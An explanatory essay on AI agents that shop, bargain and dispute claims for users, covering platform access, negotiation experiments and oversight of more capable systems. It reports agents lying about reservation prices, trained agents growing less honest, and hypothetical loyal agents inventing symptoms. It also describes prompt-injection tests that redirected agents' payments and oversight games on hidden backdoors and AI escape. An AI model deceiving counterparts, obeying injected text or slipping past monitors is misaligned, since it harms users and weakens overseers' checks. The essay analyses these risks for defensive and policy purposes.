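Amazon has also used its terms of service against a much larger company. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an agent Meta had launched twelve days earlier, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether outside apps may sell its goods, as restaurants can with delivery apps. It also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Meta as saying that Muse can't see passwords, asks users before it takes sensitive actions, and has a second agent approve whatever it sends online.

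Amazon seems to apply the same rule to itself. It says its own agent for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But Amazon also has commercial reasons to block other companies' agents. Perplexity accuses it of protecting its own AI tools and its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that Amazon loses little by blocking agents for now, because people mostly use them for research, though agents could later send buyers to other shops.

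Amazon's strongest argument is probably that it has the right to set terms, because it can make that argument without proving that any particular agent is dangerous. The argument is most persuasive for a restaurant that doesn't want a delivery app to take orders in its name, and less so for a company that people can't easily avoid. If the patient's insurer banned agents from its website, the patient would have to fill in every form by hand while the insurer's system went on processing claims automatically.

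### Duties, devices and rights of access

One remedy is a legal duty of loyalty. The law of agency already requires people who act on someone else's behalf to be loyal and careful and to follow that person's instructions. Pattison and colleagues would apply the same standard to AI agents, so a shopping agent would breach that duty if it also gathered training data for its maker. A program can't pay damages, so the duty would have to bind the company behind it. Users would also have to be unable to waive the duty, or companies would put a waiver in their terms of service.

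Such a duty would cover conduct that privacy law misses. The users suing Perplexity rely on privacy law, and seek $5,000 per violation under a Californian statute. But a patient who lost money because an assistant steered them to a poor settlement may have had no data stolen. Even with a duty of loyalty, that patient would have to prove the bias, and would probably need access to the assistant's instructions or a test like the one with the kettles. The duty would therefore help users most if regulators could inspect those instructions and run the tests themselves.

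A second approach is to run the agent on the user's own device, where its maker can't watch the conversation or quietly change the instructions. But home hardware limits the user to weaker models, and Kapoor and colleagues think running the most useful agents locally will remain infeasible for some time. They suggest an encrypted private cloud instead.

Running software locally also does not guarantee that an agent serves its user. Comet runs on the user's machine, but its agent gets its next step from Perplexity's servers. Even a model that runs entirely on the user's machine keeps any preferences its developer trained into it. A local agent therefore protects its user much better from surveillance and sudden policy changes than from biases introduced in training.

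Amazon's block stops even loyal agents that run on local hardware, so Pattison and colleagues propose a presumptive right of access. Anyone allowed to use a service should normally be able to send an authenticated agent to use it for them. Platforms would disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means that works, and only if the benefits justified the burden on users.

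Acceptable reasons would include fraud, privacy, safety and server load. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person for a single request. A support group could ask to remain for humans only. Protecting a company from competitors would not be an acceptable reason. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue would be either, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

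This proposal could end a standoff. Amazon objects that agents hide what they are, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its maker has good reason to hide it. If platforms had to admit any agent that identified itself, unless the platform could show a specific danger, makers would risk much less by having their agents identify themselves.

Existing American law offers limited help. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might act against a platform that promises full access but secretly blocks agents. Competition law is less promising because courts generally do not require companies to help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues think transparency rules have the best chance in legislatures. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents in June 2026.

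A right of access could also backfire. Meta is a platform company that depends on advertising, so if Amazon had to admit Meta's Muse, Meta might steer shoppers instead of Amazon. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by granting access only to agents whose makers accept a duty of loyalty to the user. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose could certify that an agent's maker has accepted this duty.

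### When loyalty harms other people

An agent that serves only its user can harm everyone else. A patient's perfectly loyal assistant might invent symptoms to get a scan approved, or reserve every free appointment in the city so that the patient could choose later. Kapoor and colleagues concede that advocates don't solve fraud, cybercrime and harassment by agents, and may embolden malicious users. They suggest using defensive agents to find and stop harmful ones.

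Human professions deal with this by limiting loyalty. A lawyer must take the client's side but may not forge evidence. Pattison and colleagues want a similar limit for agents, with platforms allowed to block conduct that would be illegal if the user did it in person, such as fraud or insider trading. This would stop agents from inventing symptoms but perhaps not from hoarding appointments, which may be legal. The law may have had no reason to forbid hoarding, because one person with a telephone could never have booked all the appointments.

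Somebody also has to enforce the limits, and the developer can best do this through training. But the same training could make an agent refuse to help users cancel a subscription or complain about the developer. A limit set by public law that outsiders can test is less open to this abuse than one a company writes for itself.

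## Bargaining between a stronger and a weaker agent

A loyal assistant still has to get the insurer to pay. Suppose the insurer refuses to cover a $1,200 scan, and an outside reviewer would overturn the refusal half the time. If the paperwork and the wait cost the patient the equivalent of $200, a review is worth $400 to the patient on average. It would cost the insurer $800 on average, made up of $600 in expected payment and $200 for handling the case. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement between $400 and $800 to a review, and their agents bargain over the amount.

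Economists call $400 and $800 the two sides' reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept before turning to its best alternative. The $400 difference between them is the surplus. If both sides know both prices and are otherwise equal, a standard prediction, called the Nash bargaining solution, is that they split the surplus evenly. The price is then (b + s)/2, where b is the most the paying side would pay and s is the least the other side would accept, so here it is $600.

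Each side's alternative to a deal sets the range of possible settlements, and a competent opponent should not settle outside that range, however skilled the other agent is. A patient who needs the scan this week may value a slow review at only $100. The range then runs from $100 to $800, and an even split gives that patient $450.

Patience affects who does better within the range. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two bargainers who take turns making offers. Suppose each round of delay reduces a deal to a fraction δ₁ of its value for the side that offers first, and δ₂ for the other side. The first side then gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the surplus. With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, that is 71%. If the two values are swapped, so that the first side is the less patient one, it gets 36%.

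Information matters because each side acts on what it believes. The insurer knows how often reviewers overturn refusals like this one. A patient who thinks the chance is one in ten would decide a review isn't worth the trouble, and might accept almost any offer. Skill covers everything else, such as opening with a good offer, conceding slowly and not revealing one's limit.

A better agent mainly improves its principal's information and skill. It can't give the patient a second insurer or the health to wait, but it can make an existing alternative cheaper to use. If the assistant did nearly all the paperwork and the patient's cost fell from $200 to $20, the review would be worth $580 and the even split would rise to $690. Agents may help more where there are many sellers. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, points out that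 an agent can negotiate with several of them at once.

### Project Deal

The best evidence on what a weaker agent costs its user in trades of real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office to trade their own belongings through Claude agents, with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack channels without consulting anyone.

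Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't find out which market it was until they had completed a survey about all four. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

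In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed about 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so having the weaker model cost people about 12 to 13% of the average price, whether they were buying or selling. In one case, the same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that these figures may overstate the price effects if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities to trade.

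The participants' bargaining instructions seemed to matter much less. Some had asked for tough haggling, and their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for those, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less either.

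Few participants seemed to notice which model had served them. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the models apart, but these people could compare their results across all four markets, an advantage ordinary users lack.

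Losses that people don't notice are hard to correct. Users replace an agent that crashes, but if it sells a bike for $38 that could have fetched $65, they see no sign that anything went wrong, so they may keep the agent and recommend it to friends. Its maker then has little reason to improve it. A patient whose agent settles for $450 won't learn that a better one would have got $700, whereas the insurer settles thousands of cases and can work out which agents give in early.

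Project Deal is limited evidence because it took place at one firm, among volunteers who knew each other, some of whom wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. The stakes were small, and both models came from the same developer, which also ran the study and sells the better model. No participant was a company that had built its agent to get the most out of strangers, so the experiment didn't measure how much a weak agent would lose to an agent built that way.

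### Does the better model always win?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that weaker agents lose money, but that sellers with weak agents lose much more than buyers with weak agents. They had nine models bargain with each other over real cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, played both sides. When one of three weaker models replaced it on one side, that model paid 1 to 2% more as the buyer or received 7 to 14% less as the seller.

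In Anthropic's experiment, weak buyers and weak sellers lost about equally. The retail price in the other study may explain the difference. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only about 6% off that price when it bought from itself, so a weak buyer had little discount to lose unless it paid more than retail. A weak seller could lose much more. Anthropic's employees were trading second-hand goods such as a broken bike, with no retail price to limit what a weak buyer would pay. If this explanation is right, a posted price protects shoppers with weak agents, but the patient has no such protection, because nobody posts a price for settling a disputed claim.

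*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) studied the people who instruct the agents. Each participant wrote one playbook for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their playbooks as often as they liked, and they earned more when their agents did better.

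The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. They report that better models made little difference.

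Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with its own results, in which the model mattered and the instructions hardly did. Differences between the experiments' designs may explain part of the tension. Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness. Participants in the Camry experiment also wrote their own playbooks, so people who wrote poor instructions got poor agents. Anthropic's employees only had to answer Claude's questions, which probably evened out differences in how well they could write instructions. An assistant that interviews its user before it bargains may therefore be a simple way to help people with little machine fluency, though neither experiment tested this directly.

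A larger and newer experiment suggests that a model's general ability is a poor guide to the terms it will get. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 did slightly better as the buyer than the weaker GPT-5-mini, getting 37.9% of the surplus compared with 35.2%.

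This pattern did not hold between developers. Alibaba's top Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other developers' top models. When models from the same developer bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Someone choosing an agent would therefore want to know how it bargains in the role they need it for, which general rankings of models don't measure.

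Ability mattered much more for avoiding blunders. Models in the lowest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. An agent that occasionally accepts a ruinous deal may be more dangerous to a weaker party than one that always does a few percent worse.

Patience had by far the largest effect on how agents divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience in its prompt, and they point out that a principal who badly needs a deal could likewise tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait. This might offset one of a poor principal's main disadvantages if the other side believed the agent. In the experiment, both agents knew how patient the other was supposed to be. An insurer might not believe a medical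 patient's agent that claimed to be in no hurry, and if the bluff failed, the patient would still have to wait.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, another recent experiment, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models haggle with a copy of itself over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. The uninformed side did better with every model, although theory predicts that the informed side can take most of the surplus. Buyers who didn't know the seller's reservation price got 58 to 70% of the surplus, because the uninformed side made an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it. The informed agents were often misleading about their reservation prices but gained little from it.

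This is encouraging for the patient, who knows far less than the insurer, but it may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents to maximise their profit, which made them better at bargaining and less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller agents together, the deals favoured sellers and the total gain from trade fell. The insurer could train its agent this way on its claims records, while the maker of the patient's assistant may have no comparable data.

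### Misleading an agent through what it reads

A negotiating agent receives both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text. This gives the other side two ways to mislead it. They can lie to it as they would to a person, with invented credentials, false deadlines or rumours about competitors. They can also use prompt injection, which means writing text that looks like an instruction from somebody the agent should obey. For example, if a restaurant's description says that the reader must always choose this restaurant, an agent might comply where a person would ignore it.

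Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many disclosed them when a seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers with large budgets ended up paying more than the retail price. Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The patient's assistant could make the same mistake by telling the insurer that the patient would accept $400.

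In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent could search for businesses, question their agents, receive offers and pay. An order missing even one required item or feature was worth nothing to the customer, who still paid for it.

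In the manipulation tests, a business advertised itself with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or a milder or stronger prompt injection. Bansal and colleagues compared the number of payments it received with the number it received when its description was honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but with the stronger injection the manipulative restaurant received an average of 1.6 of three possible payments.

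GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulator, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. Someone who runs a small model like these at home for privacy might therefore be easier to cheat.

Businesses could also gain an unfair advantage without saying anything false. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business would then gain more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices. An insurer could exploit the same weakness by making a quick, low offer.

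When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Agents can therefore improve their principals' alternatives by comparing thousands of options only if they compare them better than these models did.

These figures come from invented customers and businesses and from models that were current in 2025. Newer models may resist the same tricks better, but manipulators can also invent new tricks. The simulation had no repeat business, so a restaurant that lied didn't lose customers later. In a real market, a bad reputation or a lawsuit might discourage some of the lying, but only if somebody discovers it.

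### Is a weak agent better than none?

Wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and assistants to bargain for them. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could bring similar help to everyone else, for example by negotiating terms and challenging unfair charges. Their proposals on access for agents rest partly on this point. On this view, a weak agent should be compared with what the person would have done without it, rather than with a strong agent. Many people never haggle over a price or contest a refusal, because the effort isn't worth it or they don't know how. If the patient would otherwise have given up, a $450 settlement leaves them $450 better off.

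The experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers some evidence that a buyer can do better with a weak agent than with none. Against DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, GPT-3.5 got about 3% off the retail price, roughly half what DeepSeek-R1 got as a buyer. Someone who simply paid the retail price would have got no discount. But the comparison covers only negotiations that all the pairs of models completed successfully, so it leaves out those in which a weak agent failed to reach a deal. Sellers who expected every buyer to send an agent might also raise their retail prices.

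*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared AI help with no help more directly. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, one with an AI adviser that could suggest offers, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with an AI delegate that could bargain for the player. On every turn, players decided whether to use the AI or act alone.

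Only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The gains of unassisted players who traded with delegates also rose, by 21.6%, because the delegates proposed trades that were good for both sides and that people tended to miss. Facing an agent without having one is therefore not always bad, at least where there are better trades to find. When the two sides are only dividing a fixed sum, as in much of the patient's dispute, any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

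More players chose the adviser as their favourite (44%) than the delegate (19%). They often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, which cost them money because the AI was better at this game than people are. Changing or ignoring a weak agent's suggestions might improve the result. The experiment therefore supports delegating to a capable agent, but it provides little evidence about how a weak agent would fare against a strong one, since everyone in a group had access to the same AI.

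A direct test would put a strong agent against people bargaining alone and against similar people with a weak agent. *PieArena* (2026) describes an experiment that covers part of this, in which students on a negotiation course bargained alone against an AI agent and reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions. The deal rate doesn't measure how good the terms were for the students. Imas and colleagues also plan to study agents that bargain with people.

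There are good reasons to think a weak agent is sometimes worse than none. In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Bansal and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much. If an agent saves its user 3% on each of ten deals but makes a mistake that costs 30% on the eleventh, the savings are gone. People who bargain for themselves make mistakes too, but they are unlikely to forget their budget.

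An automatic check on whether a deal is profitable could prevent many of these losses, and Liang and Xu recommend one, at least for weaker models. For a consumer, the equivalent is a program outside the model that blocks any payment above the user's limit. The program only compares two numbers, so no argument can change its result. If it blocked any settlement below $400, the assistant could still negotiate badly, but it couldn't accept less than a review is worth to the patient.

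The safeguard doesn't stop the insurer from learning the patient's limit from a careless assistant and offering $401. A limit on the price also doesn't restrict the other terms, such as a clause that gives up the patient's right to claim for later treatment. When a settlement includes other terms like these, the patient would do better to read the final version, or have somebody else read it, before the assistant accepts.

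With a limit in place, a weak agent is probably better than none for routine purchases and small claims that people would otherwise not contest. A weak agent is a poor replacement for a competent human adviser when the stakes are high and the terms are complicated. Even a very good agent barely changes how an insurer fares without a deal, because losing one patient out of millions costs it very little. Patients would have to bargain as a group to make losing them expensive for the insurer.

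## Detecting misconduct by a more capable system

Patients can object to an insurer's practice, alone or as a group, only if somebody has noticed it. A patient's assistant might miss that the insurer's system refuses every scan of one type without reading the doctor's notes. But the assistant only has to recognise the misconduct from the evidence it has, which may take much less ability than the insurer's system needs to process millions of claims.

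### Checking and producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Nobody knows how to split a well-chosen 600-digit number into its two prime factors on today's computers, but if somebody names the factors, a laptop can check them instantly by multiplying. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of searching required. Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce one by trying candidates until one passes, but there may be far too many to try. Computer scientists don't know whether there is a general way to avoid this search, a problem called P versus NP.

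Parts of a medical dispute work the same way. An assistant may need hours to find the one clause in a long policy that covers a scan, but the patient can read that clause in a minute. If the insurer's system claims that clause 14 excludes the scan, even a weak assistant can check by reading clause 14. It would have more trouble checking a claim that nothing in the policy covers the scan, because it would have to understand the whole document.

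Checking an answer may have less of an advantage over producing one when the answer is a plain fact. Somebody who doesn't know when a regulator approved a drug can't tell whether a stated year is right without looking it up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model was no better at checking factual answers than at producing them, but disputes that this holds for facts in general. It also cites cases in which models seem to be better at producing answers than at checking them.

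### Proofs that a small program can check

In mathematics, a simple program can check a system's proofs no matter how capable that system is. Lean, the proof language used in the Erdős benchmark, has a core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules. The kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). The software that writes the proofs can be far larger and full of faults, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains.

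The kernel may still contain a bug that lets someone prove a false statement, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends independently written checkers as a safeguard. The formal statement may also differ from what people think it means. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) therefore places trust in the kernel and the statement, never in the model that wrote the proof.

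OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical proofs shows how much a formal check helps. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Anyone can therefore confirm those theorems without trusting OpenAI or following the argument.

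Experts have to check the other results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts had spotted the error, which is encouraging because it suggests that people can find mistakes in solutions to problems they had not solved themselves. But experts can't read hundreds of manuscripts quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks that some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

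Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written version may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an argument for a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the original argument was sound.

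Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI says that its model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five and so proves something weaker. The critics do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

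Formal checks also work for some software. *Keel* (2026) describes a small checker for the Linux operating system. A program meant to run in the core of the system can come with a certificate, a formal argument that it is safe, and the checker tests the certificate. AI tools helped write the proof that the checker is sound, but its developers relied on Lean to confirm the proof.

Extending this to an insurer is much harder. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, easy to run and impossible for a producer to learn to fool exist only where formal rules settle the matter, as they do for proofs, running programs and games. Lean might confirm that a refusal follows from the policy and the facts the insurer entered, but it couldn't confirm that those facts match the patient's condition or decide whether a scan is "medically necessary".

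### Checking ordinary arguments

Without a formal check, the assistant has to read and judge the insurer's reasons. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar skill by asking 29 models to find mistakes in written solutions to olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as right or wrong. When these three models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually larger than the share they had written correctly. So a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

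But the weakest checker approved nearly every step, so its approval was little evidence that a step was correct. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B caught only about 10% of the wrong steps, while GPT-5 caught about 79%. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the small models that fell for fake awards in Microsoft's simulated market, caught about 57%. All three accepted at least 93% of the correct steps.

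Even a fairly good watcher raises mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. If 20 out of 1,000 refusals are improper, an assistant that judges refusals as well as GPT-OSS-20B judged proofs would flag about 11 of them, along with 68 of the 980 proper ones. About one flag in seven would be right. A regulator couldn't punish anybody on that basis, but could use the flags to choose which cases to read closely.

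Stronger systems also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to over 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the models giving the answers improved, the checkers caught a much smaller share of their mistakes. More capable models were generally better checkers, but when checking strong models' answers, GPT-4o was sometimes little more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

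Newer small models may be closer to the frontier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging written proofs of competition problems. They were up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better instructions could help a cheap assistant a lot. But these experiments all tested whether models could catch honest mistakes, and a system trying to mislead its checker might be harder to catch.

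### How the odds change with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied contests in which one side does try to mislead the other. They treat oversight as a game between a watcher and a watched system. Each model gets two Elo ratings, one for how well it plays as the watcher and one for how well it plays as the watched system. The watcher's chance of winning is

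p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the watcher's rating in its role and E_H is the watched system's rating in the opposite role. Equal ratings give the watcher a 50% chance. A watcher that is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one that is 200 points behind wins 24%, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%. If winning means catching a fraud, the last watcher does about as well as an auditor who catches one fraud in ten.

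More looks could improve these odds. If each look has a 9% chance of success, ten independent looks have about a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Independence is doubtful, though, because a model that misses something once will often miss it again. More looks also produce more false alarms. With a 7% false-alarm rate per look, ten independent looks would wrongly flag about half of honest cases.

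Pandit and colleagues found that it hardly helped to have a watcher check repeatedly and act only when most of its checks agreed. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by GPT-OSS-20B was barely better than a single quick check, whereas letting the model think longer before giving one verdict improved its score substantially.

The ratings in the formula measure skill in one role, which can differ from general ability. A brilliant mathematician, for example, may be bad at spotting a liar. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected role skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rise with general ability, then level off once further ability no longer helps. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.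 Results from a simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern.

A gap in general ability therefore can't be used directly in the formula. For example, the 92-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on professional work could be smaller or larger if Kimi were monitoring Claude.

Engels and colleagues measured role skill in four games:

| Game | What the watcher does | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
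|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Watcher | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Joins a group that tries to identify a hidden enemy | Watcher | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden functions in a program | Watched system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Watcher | 9.4% |

The estimates in the last column are for chains of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Oversight must succeed at every link, so two links that each succeed 70% of the time give a 49% chance overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of links for each game. They allowed chains with a single link, so one overseer working alone could do no better under the same assumptions. The estimates are much higher for Debate than for the other games, but a judge in Debate would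 be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. For all four games, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

The third column probably matters more for the future than the success rates. Suppose a watcher is 100 points behind in role skill, and both systems then gain 200 points of general ability. If the watcher gains one point of role skill per general point and the watched system gains half a point, the gap closes and the watcher's chance of success rises from 36% to 50%. If those rates are reversed, the gap doubles and the watcher's chance falls to 24%. So as AI improves, some kinds of misconduct could become easier to detect while others become harder. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that added ability helps the watcher more.

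In Backdoor Code, though, the outcome didn't depend only on detection, because the watched system also lost if its altered program didn't work. More capable models won more often because more of their programs worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working programs, more capable models were no better at getting them past the watcher. This makes the slopes for that game less alarming.

The study has other limits. The models were playing assigned roles, and another model narrated the wargames and decided who had won. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Later theoretical work includes *Minimal Oversight* (2026), which proposes a formal test for when oversight hides an agent's true competence instead of revealing it. But researchers would need to measure the slopes again with current models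 to learn which side now gains more from added ability.

### What an outsider can see

Even an excellent monitor can only find problems in work it can examine. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders cannot check it for errors, however good their tools.

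OpenAI's larger October release was also only partly open. It included summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), but OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

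Outsiders need to know about a system's failures to judge how reliable it is, just as a patient needs to know about an insurer's other refusals to judge the insurer. Twenty improper refusals out of 25 would suggest a deliberate practice, while 20 out of 100,000 would look more like occasional mistakes. A patient who sees only one refusal can't tell which pattern it belongs to.

The patient's assistant normally sees only the letter. The insurer also has logs, which may show which documents its system opened and what it did with them. If the insurer rents the model, the developer may be the only one who can examine the model's internal workings or find out how it was trained.

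More ability can't make up for evidence that the assistant doesn't have. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that the insurer's system never read the notes. If the system would have sent the same letter either way, the letter leaves that chance at 30%, and a more capable assistant couldn't learn anything more from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

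odds after the letter = odds before × (chance of this letter if the notes were unread ÷ chance of this letter if they were read)

When the two chances are equal, the odds stay the same. But suppose that, according to the letter, the patient never tried physiotherapy, while the notes record six months of it. If 20% of letters contain such a mistake when the system hasn't read the notes, and 2% when it has, finding the mistake multiplies the odds that the system never read them by ten. The chance rises from 30% to about 81%. Even a cheap assistant could spot this mistake by checking the letter against the patient's copy of the notes.

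A weak assistant with good access can therefore do better than a strong one without it. If a complete log shows that the system never opened the notes, the assistant hardly has to infer anything. But the insurer holds the log and has little reason to hand over a record that incriminates it. The patient may need a legal right to see the log, and an outside auditor may have to confirm that nothing is missing.

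Another option is to make the insurer give reasons that are easy to check, much as a program for Linux can come with a certificate. Each refusal could name the clause it relies on and quote the relevant passage from the doctor's notes. A small model on a phone could confirm that the clause exists and the quotation is accurate. It would still have to judge whether the passage fairly represents the notes as a whole, and the weakest models in the proof-checking experiments were bad at that kind of judgement.

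## Letting two strong systems argue before a weaker judge

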